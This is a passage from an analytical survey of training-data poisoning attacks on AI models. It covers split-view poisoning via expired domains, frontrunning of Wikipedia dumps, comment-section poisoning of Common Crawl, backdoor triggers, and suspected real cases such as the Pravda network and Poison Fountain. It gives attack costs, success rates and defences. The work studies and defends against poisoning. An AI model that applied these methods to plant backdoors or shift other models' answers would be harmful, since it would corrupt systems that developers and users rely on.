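The experiments described so far start with the poison already in the training set. Carlini and colleagues measured whether an outsider could put it there. Their paper first appeared in 2023, and a security conference published a revised version in 2024.

They assume an attacker with little money or skill who knows only what the aggregator has published. They also assume that the attacker cannot change captions or add addresses to an index, and that everyone who maintains or downloads the dataset is honest. Even under these limits, they found one way to poison index datasets and another to poison snapshots.

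### Web addresses that change hands

The attack on index datasets exploits the delay between the aggregator's collection and the developer's download. Carlini and colleagues call it split-view poisoning because the two see different files at the same address.

An outsider can take control of a web address by buying its domain, the part that names the website, once the previous holder stops paying for it. The new holder can then serve any file from any address on the domain. They don't need to know when developers will download the dataset, since every later download fetches the new files. Criminals have already used lapsed domains for other purposes, such as taking over the web addresses of defunct banks.

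To measure the opportunity, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets. They counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centres, in both May and August 2022, found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains were for sale at a registrar's ordinary price, leaving out those that speculators held for resale. They later added three datasets released in 2023. These are nine of the thirteen:

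| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
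| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Older datasets generally have more expired addresses, but age is not the only factor. COYO-700M and LAION-2B-en came out in the same year, yet the share of expired addresses in COYO-700M is five times as large. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, someone could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of it for $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and some of the domains had lapsed in the meantime.

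At July 2023 prices, someone could have bought enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. If domains have kept lapsing at a similar pace, a larger share of each dataset will be open to purchase now.

### Who still downloads an old list

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, and many developers might reuse an old copy. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought six domains from each dataset, the three with the most pictures and three chosen at random, and recorded who requested the pictures. Their server answered every request with an error message, so nobody received poisoned data.

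The server ran for twelve months from August 2022 and received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search crawlers and other visitors unconnected with the datasets. An internet address counted as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's pictures on the six domains, including at least one from each, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests to the domains. For CC-3M, these rules cut the monthly number of internet addresses from 2,401 to 64.

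By this standard, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. This figure covers six months of tracking, although the server ran for twelve. The count probably misses people who spread a download over several machines and people who download only part of a dataset, as is common with the largest ones. LAION-2B-en, for example, serves mainly as a source for smaller collections such as LAION-Aesthetics.

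The order of the requests is further evidence that these were real downloads. Most visitors requested pictures in the index's random order, which someone browsing the web would not have followed by chance.

### Misleading a model with other people's captions

In Carlini and Terzis's earlier attack, the attacker wrote false captions for the poisoned pictures, but someone who buys a domain has to use the captions already in the index. To test whether an attack can work with those captions, Carlini and colleagues chose ten labels, such as "apple", and one unrelated picture for each. For each label, they found 1,000 pictures whose captions contained the word and whose domains were for sale. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced each label's 1,000 pictures with its unrelated picture, then trained a CLIP-style model on the whole collection. The domains for all ten labels would have cost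 no more than $1,000.

The model assigned the attacker's label to six of the ten pictures, so the paper's 60 per cent success rate comes from ten targets in a single model. A second test used ten harmless pictures and captions that the index marked as unsafe. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which relies on a CLIP model, wrongly flagged nine of the ten pictures.

Each target required poisoning 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, far less than $60 would have bought. But the attacker has to find enough suitable captions on domains that are for sale, so only some labels are available. The poison also consisted of 1,000 copies of the same picture, and a filter for duplicates would remove most of them.

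### A search for real attacks

For years, anyone could have bought these domains, so Carlini and colleagues searched for ones that had changed owner since the dataset's release and now served different pictures.

The researchers had the original pictures for CC-3M. Among domains with more than ten pictures in the dataset, only one fitted the pattern. Its new owner was a speculator, and the site returned an advertisement in place of every picture. A stricter comparison, which flags any change to a file, found two more domains. In both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse, then renewed it and saved the pictures in a new format.

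For LAION-400M, they had only the numerical features that a CLIP model computed from the original pictures. By this measure, 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. They examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

So many harmless changes make an attack hard to detect. Most of the domains were not examined, and a careful attacker could have kept each poisoned picture similar enough to the original to escape notice. The search also covered only purchased domains, so it would have missed a website owner who swapped pictures on their own site.

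### Hash checks and what they cost

Checking cryptographic hashes prevents split-view poisoning only if the aggregator computed them before any attack. The developer also has to trust that the aggregator recorded the right hashes.

Rejecting pictures whose hashes have changed also discards harmless ones. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded the pictures from the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who enforced the check would have kept a third of the dataset. The other 1.8 million had changed, typically because a website had resized or re-encoded them.

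A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of the harmless pictures. COYO-700M already includes perceptual hashes. They offer little protection against an attack, because attackers can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the recorded one.

Publishing hashes is also not enough if download tools ignore them. PubFig and FaceScrub both included cryptographic hashes but had no official download tool. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial tools for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The PubFig tool did so only if the user ran a separate script. LAION's larger datasets had a version with hashes computed from each image's address and caption, so the hashes would not change if someone replaced the picture.

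After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, released hashes of the pictures. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the tool responsible for about three quarters of the requests to their server, an option to check these hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. A hash computed years after collection can detect only later changes to the picture.

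The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it exposes no fundamental flaw in established security. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade, and from three more released after the paper's first version. The reviewers are right that integrity checks were a well-known remedy. The measurements are evidence about what dataset maintainers do in practice, and the CC-3M figures suggest one reason they had not adopted the checks.

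### Wikipedia edits that outlast their correction

Snapshot datasets have a different weakness. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. But developers who train on Wikipedia usually use its periodic copies, known as dumps, because Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to collect the live site. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, and 1.5 per cent of the Pile.

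A dump contains whatever version of an article is current when the copying program reaches it, even if volunteers have not yet reviewed recent changes, and nobody corrects the dump afterwards. The dumps ran on a regular, public schedule, so an outsider could roughly predict when the program would copy an article. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for attacks that exploit this.

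They estimated the attack's chances of success without editing anything. An attack fails if the edit arrives after the program copies the article, or if a volunteer undoes it before then. They identified corrections in 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history by words such as "revert" in the editors' comments, and measured how soon each followed the edit before it. About half came within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, but the average was 2.5 hours because some took much longer. They then combined these delays with their uncertainty about when the program would copy each article.

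The result was 6.5 per cent for English Wikipedia. If someone made one malicious edit to each of 1,000 articles, about 65 would be expected to end up in the dump. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Wikipedia does not block the attacker or limit the number of edits. In practice it does both, so a large attack would do worse.
- The attacker makes the best possible choice of timing. The researchers chose it using the same data on which they then measured success.
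- The attacker tries only once per article. Repeated attempts on a few articles would raise the chance for each.
- Volunteers would correct poisoned edits as fast as they corrected past edits. A subtle falsehood might last longer than ordinary vandalism.

Carlini and colleagues call the figure conservative because they made cautious assumptions about the copying times, but they think it unlikely that anyone would ever poison so large a share. Later papers can omit this qualification. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cite the estimate as a reason to take pretraining attacks seriously. They describe 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia as modifiable and do not mention blocks or rate limits.

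The same analysis of 35 other languages gave estimates from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. Twenty-two were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so an outsider can predict the copying more accurately. The range is less certain than the English figure because none of the researchers was an active contributor to any Wikipedia, and they had to work out which words signal a correction in each language. The risk may still matter more in these languages because their training data often relies more heavily on Wikipedia, and the multilingual version of BERT, for example, was trained only on Wikipedia.

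### Random order and delay

Wikipedia could make the copying order random, so that an attacker would have to keep a false statement in place for the whole copying period. If the copying took 24 hours and volunteers needed 2.5 hours to find a bad edit, a single edit would miss the dump with probability

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.9

This costs little, but an attacker with many accounts could keep restoring the edit.

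The other option is for Wikipedia to copy each article, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that is corrected from 50 to 90 per cent, leaving a fifth as much in the dump. The dump would be a day older, and Wikipedia would have to decide whose corrections to trust, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete true statements.

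Both remedies rely on someone noticing the bad edit, so they would protect rarely read articles and languages with few moderators less well. They would not stop an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, changed its dumps in 2026 for other reasons. It decided in January to drop the mid-month dump and publish a new kind of XML export, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task on its public tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. In *SQL metadata files problem*, the dump team replied to a complaint from The Anome and confirmed that it now generates the database files only on the 1st of each month, rather than on the 1st and 20th.

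The stated reason for preferring the new files is stability. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) adds that engineers wanted to guarantee a level of service and turn off the old export. Neither record mentions poisoning or describes a random order or a waiting period for corrections.

The change still affects the attack, because an attacker now has one chance a month instead of two, although a vandal's edit may stay in the latest dump for longer before the next dump replaces it. The new export also works differently, drawing on a stored table of the current version of every page, which Wikimedia Phabricator describes as updated daily. The 6.5 per cent estimate relied on the timing of the old process, so it does not apply to the new one. But a bad edit can still enter the export if it is the current version when the table is updated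 and nobody corrects it before the export.

The old process still exists. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* marks the old XML dumps as deprecated, but an engineer said on the task tracker that there was no plan to remove the old system's "pages-articles" file. That file leaves out most discussion pages, so it is convenient for anyone who wants training text.

Each new export comes with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A developer can use these to check that nobody altered the file after Wikimedia released it. They don't protect against frontrunning, because a vandal's edit is already in the file when Wikimedia computes the hash.

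Developers can also avoid the public schedule. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers a live feed of every change and bulk copies on a schedule the customer chooses. A private schedule would be harder for an outsider to predict. A developer who used the live feed would receive the vandalism, but also the correction. Developers could instead use Wikimedia's full edit history to select, for each article, the latest version that stood unchanged for a day. This would apply the recommended delay without any action by Wikimedia.

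### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection from which Olmo 3's developers drew their pretraining data. About 97 per cent come from Common Crawl. Most of the Common Crawl pages have no trusted original to compare them with and no team of volunteers to correct them.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a route into this larger part of the data, the comment sections of other people's websites. Unlike the buyer of an expired domain, a commenter cannot know whether a given page will reach a training set. Graf and colleagues therefore estimated the probability, using a method they call HALFLIFE. It multiplies the chances of three events:

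P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that got through the previous stage.

A scan of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release found comments on 3.4 per cent. In a second measurement, the researchers took stored copies of pages with comments, replaced the real comments with short poisoned questions and answers, and ran the text extraction tool that Dolma 3 uses. The poison was still in the text in 71.9 per cent of cases.

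They then applied Dolma 3's filters in sequence. General rules on matters such as length and repetition kept 28.8 per cent of the pages. Language rules kept 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 per cent of what was left, so 5.5 per cent got through all the filters. Removing duplicates made no difference. Overall:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

The introduction of the paper gives 0.15 per cent, but the measured stages multiply to 0.13.

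The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent. Filtering is based on the page as a whole, not on detecting the poison, so an attacker gains little by improving the wording. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, and survival did not increase significantly.

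### How many comments an attacker would need

To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, an attacker would have to try

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Graf and colleagues say that automated posting could achieve this. Most of the 190,000 pages would have no comment section. The attacker would post on about 3.4 per cent of the total, or some 6,500 pages.

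Other parts of the calculation favour the attacker. The 3.4 per cent figure covers pages with visible comments, whether or not a stranger can add one. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23 per cent, accepted posts without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they survived the filters at the same rate, the number of pages to try would rise to about 820,000. The estimate also leaves out spam filters and moderators. It starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so it does not account for whether the crawler would return while the comment is still there.

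The comments were also much shorter than Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, averaging 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens. If the attack depends on the amount of poisoned text rather than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match the 420,000 tokens in that experiment, and would have to try more than 6 million pages to get them.

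To avoid harming users of real websites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copy of WordPress, the software behind 85 per cent of the pages with comments. With its default settings, WordPress accepted anonymous comments, which then appeared in the extracted text. The simulation shows that a comment can survive the processing, but it is much weaker evidence of how many would survive on websites whose owners are trying to stop spam. Other developers' crawlers and filters may also give different results from Dolma 3's.

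### Why advertisements fail

Automated advertising also lets strangers place content on other people's websites, often without the owner's approval. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. None contained a text advertisement, and about 93 per cent were empty placeholders. Common Crawl saves pages without running the program that loads such advertisements in a visitor's browser.

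Some other crawlers do run these programs, so the researchers used one to visit 10,000 of the pages. Most of the slots filled, but about three quarters of them used a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page, and another 5.6 per cent had text on the page itself. None of that text came from advertisers. Two thirds of it was topic suggestions from Google, and the rest was stray computer code.

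The failure is an accidental benefit of how browsers isolate advertisements. It does not extend to sponsored articles or advertisements that a website's owner places directly in the page. The study left these out because an attacker would find them hard to buy in large numbers.

### Rewriting the text before training

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of it, each into 257 to 310 pages, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph.

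Random characters, which can teach a model to write gibberish, survived in only 1.2 per cent of pages. Exact repetitions of an instruction survived in 1 per cent. For poison meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful answer survived in 70 per cent of cases but the trigger survived in only 6.7 per cent, so the backdoor would fail in most cases. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of cases.

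Paraphrasing thus removes poison that depends on exact wording but preserves most poison that depends on meaning, so it would offer little protection against false medical claims, for example. An attacker might also choose a trigger that reads like ordinary language, such as Hu and colleagues' file path, though this test did not include one.

### Weaker effects after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comment-style poison that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They mixed the poison directly into web text at rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of tokens, then instruction-tuned the trained models on clean data. They scored each model by how often it assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's brand than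 to the same answer with the names swapped.

Clean models scored between 51 and 57 per cent. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs:

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
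| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect after instruction tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The poison in these tests was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Poison in plain text without labels worked about as well before tuning, but afterwards it had no measurable effect on the largest model. Differences of two or three points may be partly noise, because there were only 20 test questions per pair.

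Zhang and colleagues designed the original version of this test and found a consistent shift after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different training text and post-training, so it is unclear whether size explains the weaker effect in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

Before tuning, the effect seems to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 709-million-parameter model's data contained about 284,000 poisoned tokens at 0.001 per cent, and the 65-million-parameter model's contained 260,000 at 0.01 per cent. Their scores rose by similar amounts, 11.1 points for the larger model and 9.5 for the smaller, even though the larger model trained on eleven times as much clean text. This is some evidence that a fixed amount of poison can also change a model's output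 on familiar subjects, although few ordinary web pages compare Citroën with Renault so directly.

The doses were large for someone posting comments. For the largest model, even 0.001 per cent is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 surviving comments. At the estimated survival rate, the attacker would have to try to comment on nearly 8 million pages to shift the tuned model by about two points. Graf and colleagues expect that a campaign could more easily make up a noticeable share of the data in a language with little text online.

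They suggest that developers remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Removing all comments would discard useful discussion. Developers could instead give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and use tools that detect repetitive comments. The study tested none of these measures.

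## Reported cases outside the laboratory

To show that someone has poisoned a working model, an investigator needs the planted items, proof that the developer trained on them, model behaviour that the items explain, and evidence of intent.

Outsiders can often find suspicious pages on the public web, and they can question a chatbot as much as they like. But they can rarely prove that the developer trained on those pages, because most developers of commercial models do not publish their training data. Even if the chatbot repeats a false claim from the pages, it may have looked the claim up while answering rather than learned it in training.

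### Learned in training or looked up

Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the results to the model's input, a process called retrieval. A false page can then change an answer without changing the model, as with prompt injection.

People often confuse retrieval with training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who posted an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, the chatbots had almost certainly retrieved the ranking from the web rather than learned it in training, because developers do not collect new data, retrain a model and release it within a day.

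If a claim is newer than the model, the model cannot have learned it in training. For older claims, turning off the chatbot's web search is a better test than comparing dates. A model that still repeats the claim probably learned it in training, though not necessarily from the suspected page.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. It put out an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people read them. One of its English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month.

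The small readership is the main evidence that the articles are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, adds in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that the sites were very hard for people to use. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with false stories to influence language models. NewsGuard also cites John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. But NewsGuard does not say that Dougan runs the network, and *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers only to a "potential intent".

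NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim three times: once neutrally, once as if the claim were true, and once in a way designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the claim, 48.22 per cent refuted it and the rest did neither. An answer counted as repeating the claim even if it included a warning to be cautious.

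56 answers, or 12 per cent, linked to a Pravda article with a false claim. Those links suggest that the chatbots retrieved the articles while answering, and one chatbot cited an article published about two weeks before the audit. About 150 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of them did not link to such an article. The models may have learned those claims in training, but the claims could also have come from the Russian outlets that Pravda copies.

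NewsGuard refers in one place to the chatbots' "retrieved data" and in another to their training data. Some press reports mentioned only training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. The audit did not test whether they had.

### Gaps in the search results

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025 they gave four chatbots 13 prompts, running each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

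The two audits' findings differ less than the rates of 33 and 5 per cent suggest. Pravda links appeared in 12 per cent of answers in NewsGuard's audit and 8 per cent in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, who counted only answers that confirmed a claim. They criticise NewsGuard for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. They also object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts and did not publish them all.

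They attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from prompts about obscure claims, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, so the chatbot that cited Pravda most was not the one that most often supported false claims.

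This is good evidence about retrieval but weak evidence about training. A model trained on Pravda's text might show the same pattern, because poisoned text would also have the least competition in training on subjects that reliable sources ignore. An attacker could also fill data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely here, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the subject.

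Later audits have found few links to Pravda but many to other Russian sources. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots with 300 queries about the war in Ukraine. About 18 per cent of the answers cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda. The share was 11 per cent for neutral questions and 24 per cent for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found Pravda cited in answers to 2 of 30 queries.

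The largest of these audits, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), covered Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election and analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6 per cent of the Russian-language answers, 9.8 per cent of the English and 4.0 per cent of the Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers mainly attribute the differences to how the assistants retrieve sources.

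None of these auditors could inspect the training data. Maristany de las Casas writes that limited access makes it impossible to tell whether LLM grooming is happening on a large scale.

Pravda could also reach training data indirectly through Wikipedia, which many developers train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles cite the network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, before training as a precaution. Their decision does not show that another model had learned from the network.

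Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to make models produce gibberish after a rare trigger, and the network has millions of articles online. Centrum.cz cites their study as showing that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size, but the experiment did not test planting a false claim about a subject as widely discussed as the war in Ukraine.

### State media that did reach training data

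The evidence is stronger for ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a public training dataset contained articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state, and traced their effect on the behaviour of commercial models.

The researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with about 730,000 such articles. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. That is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

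Commercial developers do not publish their datasets, so Waight and colleagues tested what the developers' models had memorised. They gave each model the first 10 words of 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles. The models completed 3 to almost 10 per cent of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included them.

To test the effect on answers, the researchers trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on additional Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted state-media articles on similar events had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. In a separate experiment, GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably in Chinese than in English.

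Together, these results come close to the standard of proof for a real case, but nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without the state's articles to see whether its answers change. Chinese writing may also be more favourable to China for other reasons. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence has so far been unintentional. The state wrote for human readers, so this is not data poisoning, although a deliberate campaign could work the same way.

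The commercial models in the study are now old. Messing, a co-author, repeated the memory test on newer models and found that they completed the phrases substantially more often. Developers are therefore unlikely to have removed the material since the study, though newer models may also memorise more text in general.

Training data can also become more one-sided without anyone adding to it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb datasets for pages from state-funded or state-run media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These made up 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025, but the share of them from outlets under state editorial control had risen from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent. Much of the late increase happened because independent outlets blocked crawlers. State-funded and state-run media supplied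 17.8 per cent of all Uyghur pages.

Li and colleagues also found that when they gave a model a country's state media to consult, its answers on territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. The same outlet can therefore influence a chatbot through both training and retrieval, and a biased answer alone isn't enough to tell which was responsible.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly. Artists who object to companies training on their work without permission have used Nightshade, the tool that alters pictures to disrupt the training of image generators. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement whose supporters hope that unreliable models will discourage companies from taking creative work.

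The organisers of Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, say that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that they want to damage it. Futurism reports that the campaign gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links collect computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. One organiser told The Register, a technology news site, that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies. Outsiders cannot check the claim about the members because the source is anonymous.

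TechRadar objects that poisoning would hurt other people. Users would get more false answers, and the systems most at risk might be those of hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often have narrower datasets and fewer security checks than the largest AI companies. Poison in a shared archive such as Common Crawl would also reach universities and public projects. This objection should trouble artists who only want consent or payment. It is weaker against organisers who consider the whole technology dangerous, though they would still have to justify harm to patients or bank customers.

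There is little evidence that either form of protest has worked. Futurism says it is unclear how many websites will join Poison Fountain and whether companies can easily filter out its data. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* says the campaign draws on research showing that small amounts of poisoned data can work. But that research does not show that buggy code can degrade a model trained on a vast amount of working code. Neither outlet names a deployed model that the campaign has damaged, and TechRadar gives no such example for the wider movement.

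As with Nightshade, developers can also collect as much of the campaign's poison as they like and use it to build a filter.

### Systems that learned from their users

The older cases involve companies that collected training data from their own users. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. But Tay would also repeat text on request, and Microsoft did not publish enough detail to show how many of these messages were learned rather than repeated.

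Many spam filters learn from users who mark messages as spam or as legitimate, so spammers can open many accounts and mark their own messages as legitimate. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly tried this on Gmail, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account is direct evidence that attackers have tried to corrupt a production system's training data, though it does not establish how much extra spam got through.

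Google could detect the attempts because it ran the whole system. A company in that position can see which accounts submitted reports and when, and spot a sudden increase in reports on similar messages. It can then ignore those accounts and retrain the filter on the remaining reports, or go back to an earlier version. Microsoft could likewise compare Tay's posts with the conversations that came before them.

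A developer who downloads a web dataset has no such records. Even after finding the poison, the developer may have to repeat an expensive pretraining run to be certain of removing its effect.

### What the lack of confirmed cases shows

None of the 2026 reports on Pravda, state media or Poison Fountain confirms that anyone deliberately poisoned the training data of a production language model. An earlier, partial search for purchased domains by Carlini and colleagues also found no attack on image datasets. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, surveyed the threat to defence systems, but its examples were laboratory experiments, prompt injections and the Pravda network. These reports are only a small part of the year's news, and a company may have found a case without announcing it.

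How much the silence means depends on how likely an attack is to be discovered and made public. If that probability is d for each attack, and the attacks are independent, the chance that n attacks produce no confirmed case is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each attack had a 50 per cent chance of being discovered, five attacks would all stay hidden only about 3 per cent of the time, but if the chance were 2 per cent, 30 attacks would all stay hidden about 55 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured this chance, and it must vary with the type of attack. Users noticed Tay's behaviour within hours, so the lack of cases is fair evidence that nobody has crudely wrecked a major chatbot through its training data. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor or slightly shifted a model's answers on one subject.

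Searching the data for suspicious text is also unreliable. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to check whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages, because mainstream sites carried the same narratives. The best language model did better, with an F1 score of 0.73. F1 penalises both missed pages and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Waight and colleagues similarly found that only 12 per cent of their matching documents came from known government or news sites.

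Developers could check whether the Pravda network's own pages had reached their models. The network's main domains are public, so a company could search its training data for them and publish the number of pages it finds, as Li and colleagues did with state media in FineWeb. The count would miss copies on other sites.

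## Audits of where datasets came from

To search its training data for the Pravda network's sites, a company would need a list of the datasets it had used and, within each dataset, the address of every page. Several large audits have measured how good the records of public datasets are. The auditors looked for legal and documentary faults, mainly missing or wrong licences, and did not check for tampering.

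### Licences and sources of fine-tuning datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative is a group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts. In its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Mahari, Chen and colleagues traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets that other people had packaged into 44 popular collections. Annotators gathered every licence listed for each dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers find datasets, then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself. Volunteers also read roughly 500 papers to find where the text originally came from.

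The three sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets, and the audit reduced that share to 30 per cent. Hugging Face's listing matched the auditors' finding for only 35 per cent of the datasets, but in about three quarters of the mismatches the site listed no licence and the auditors found one. A rarer but more misleading error was listing restricted data as open to commercial use. Hugging Face did this for 122 of the 432 datasets that creators had restricted to non-commercial or academic use. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the licence for a project's code for the licence for its data.

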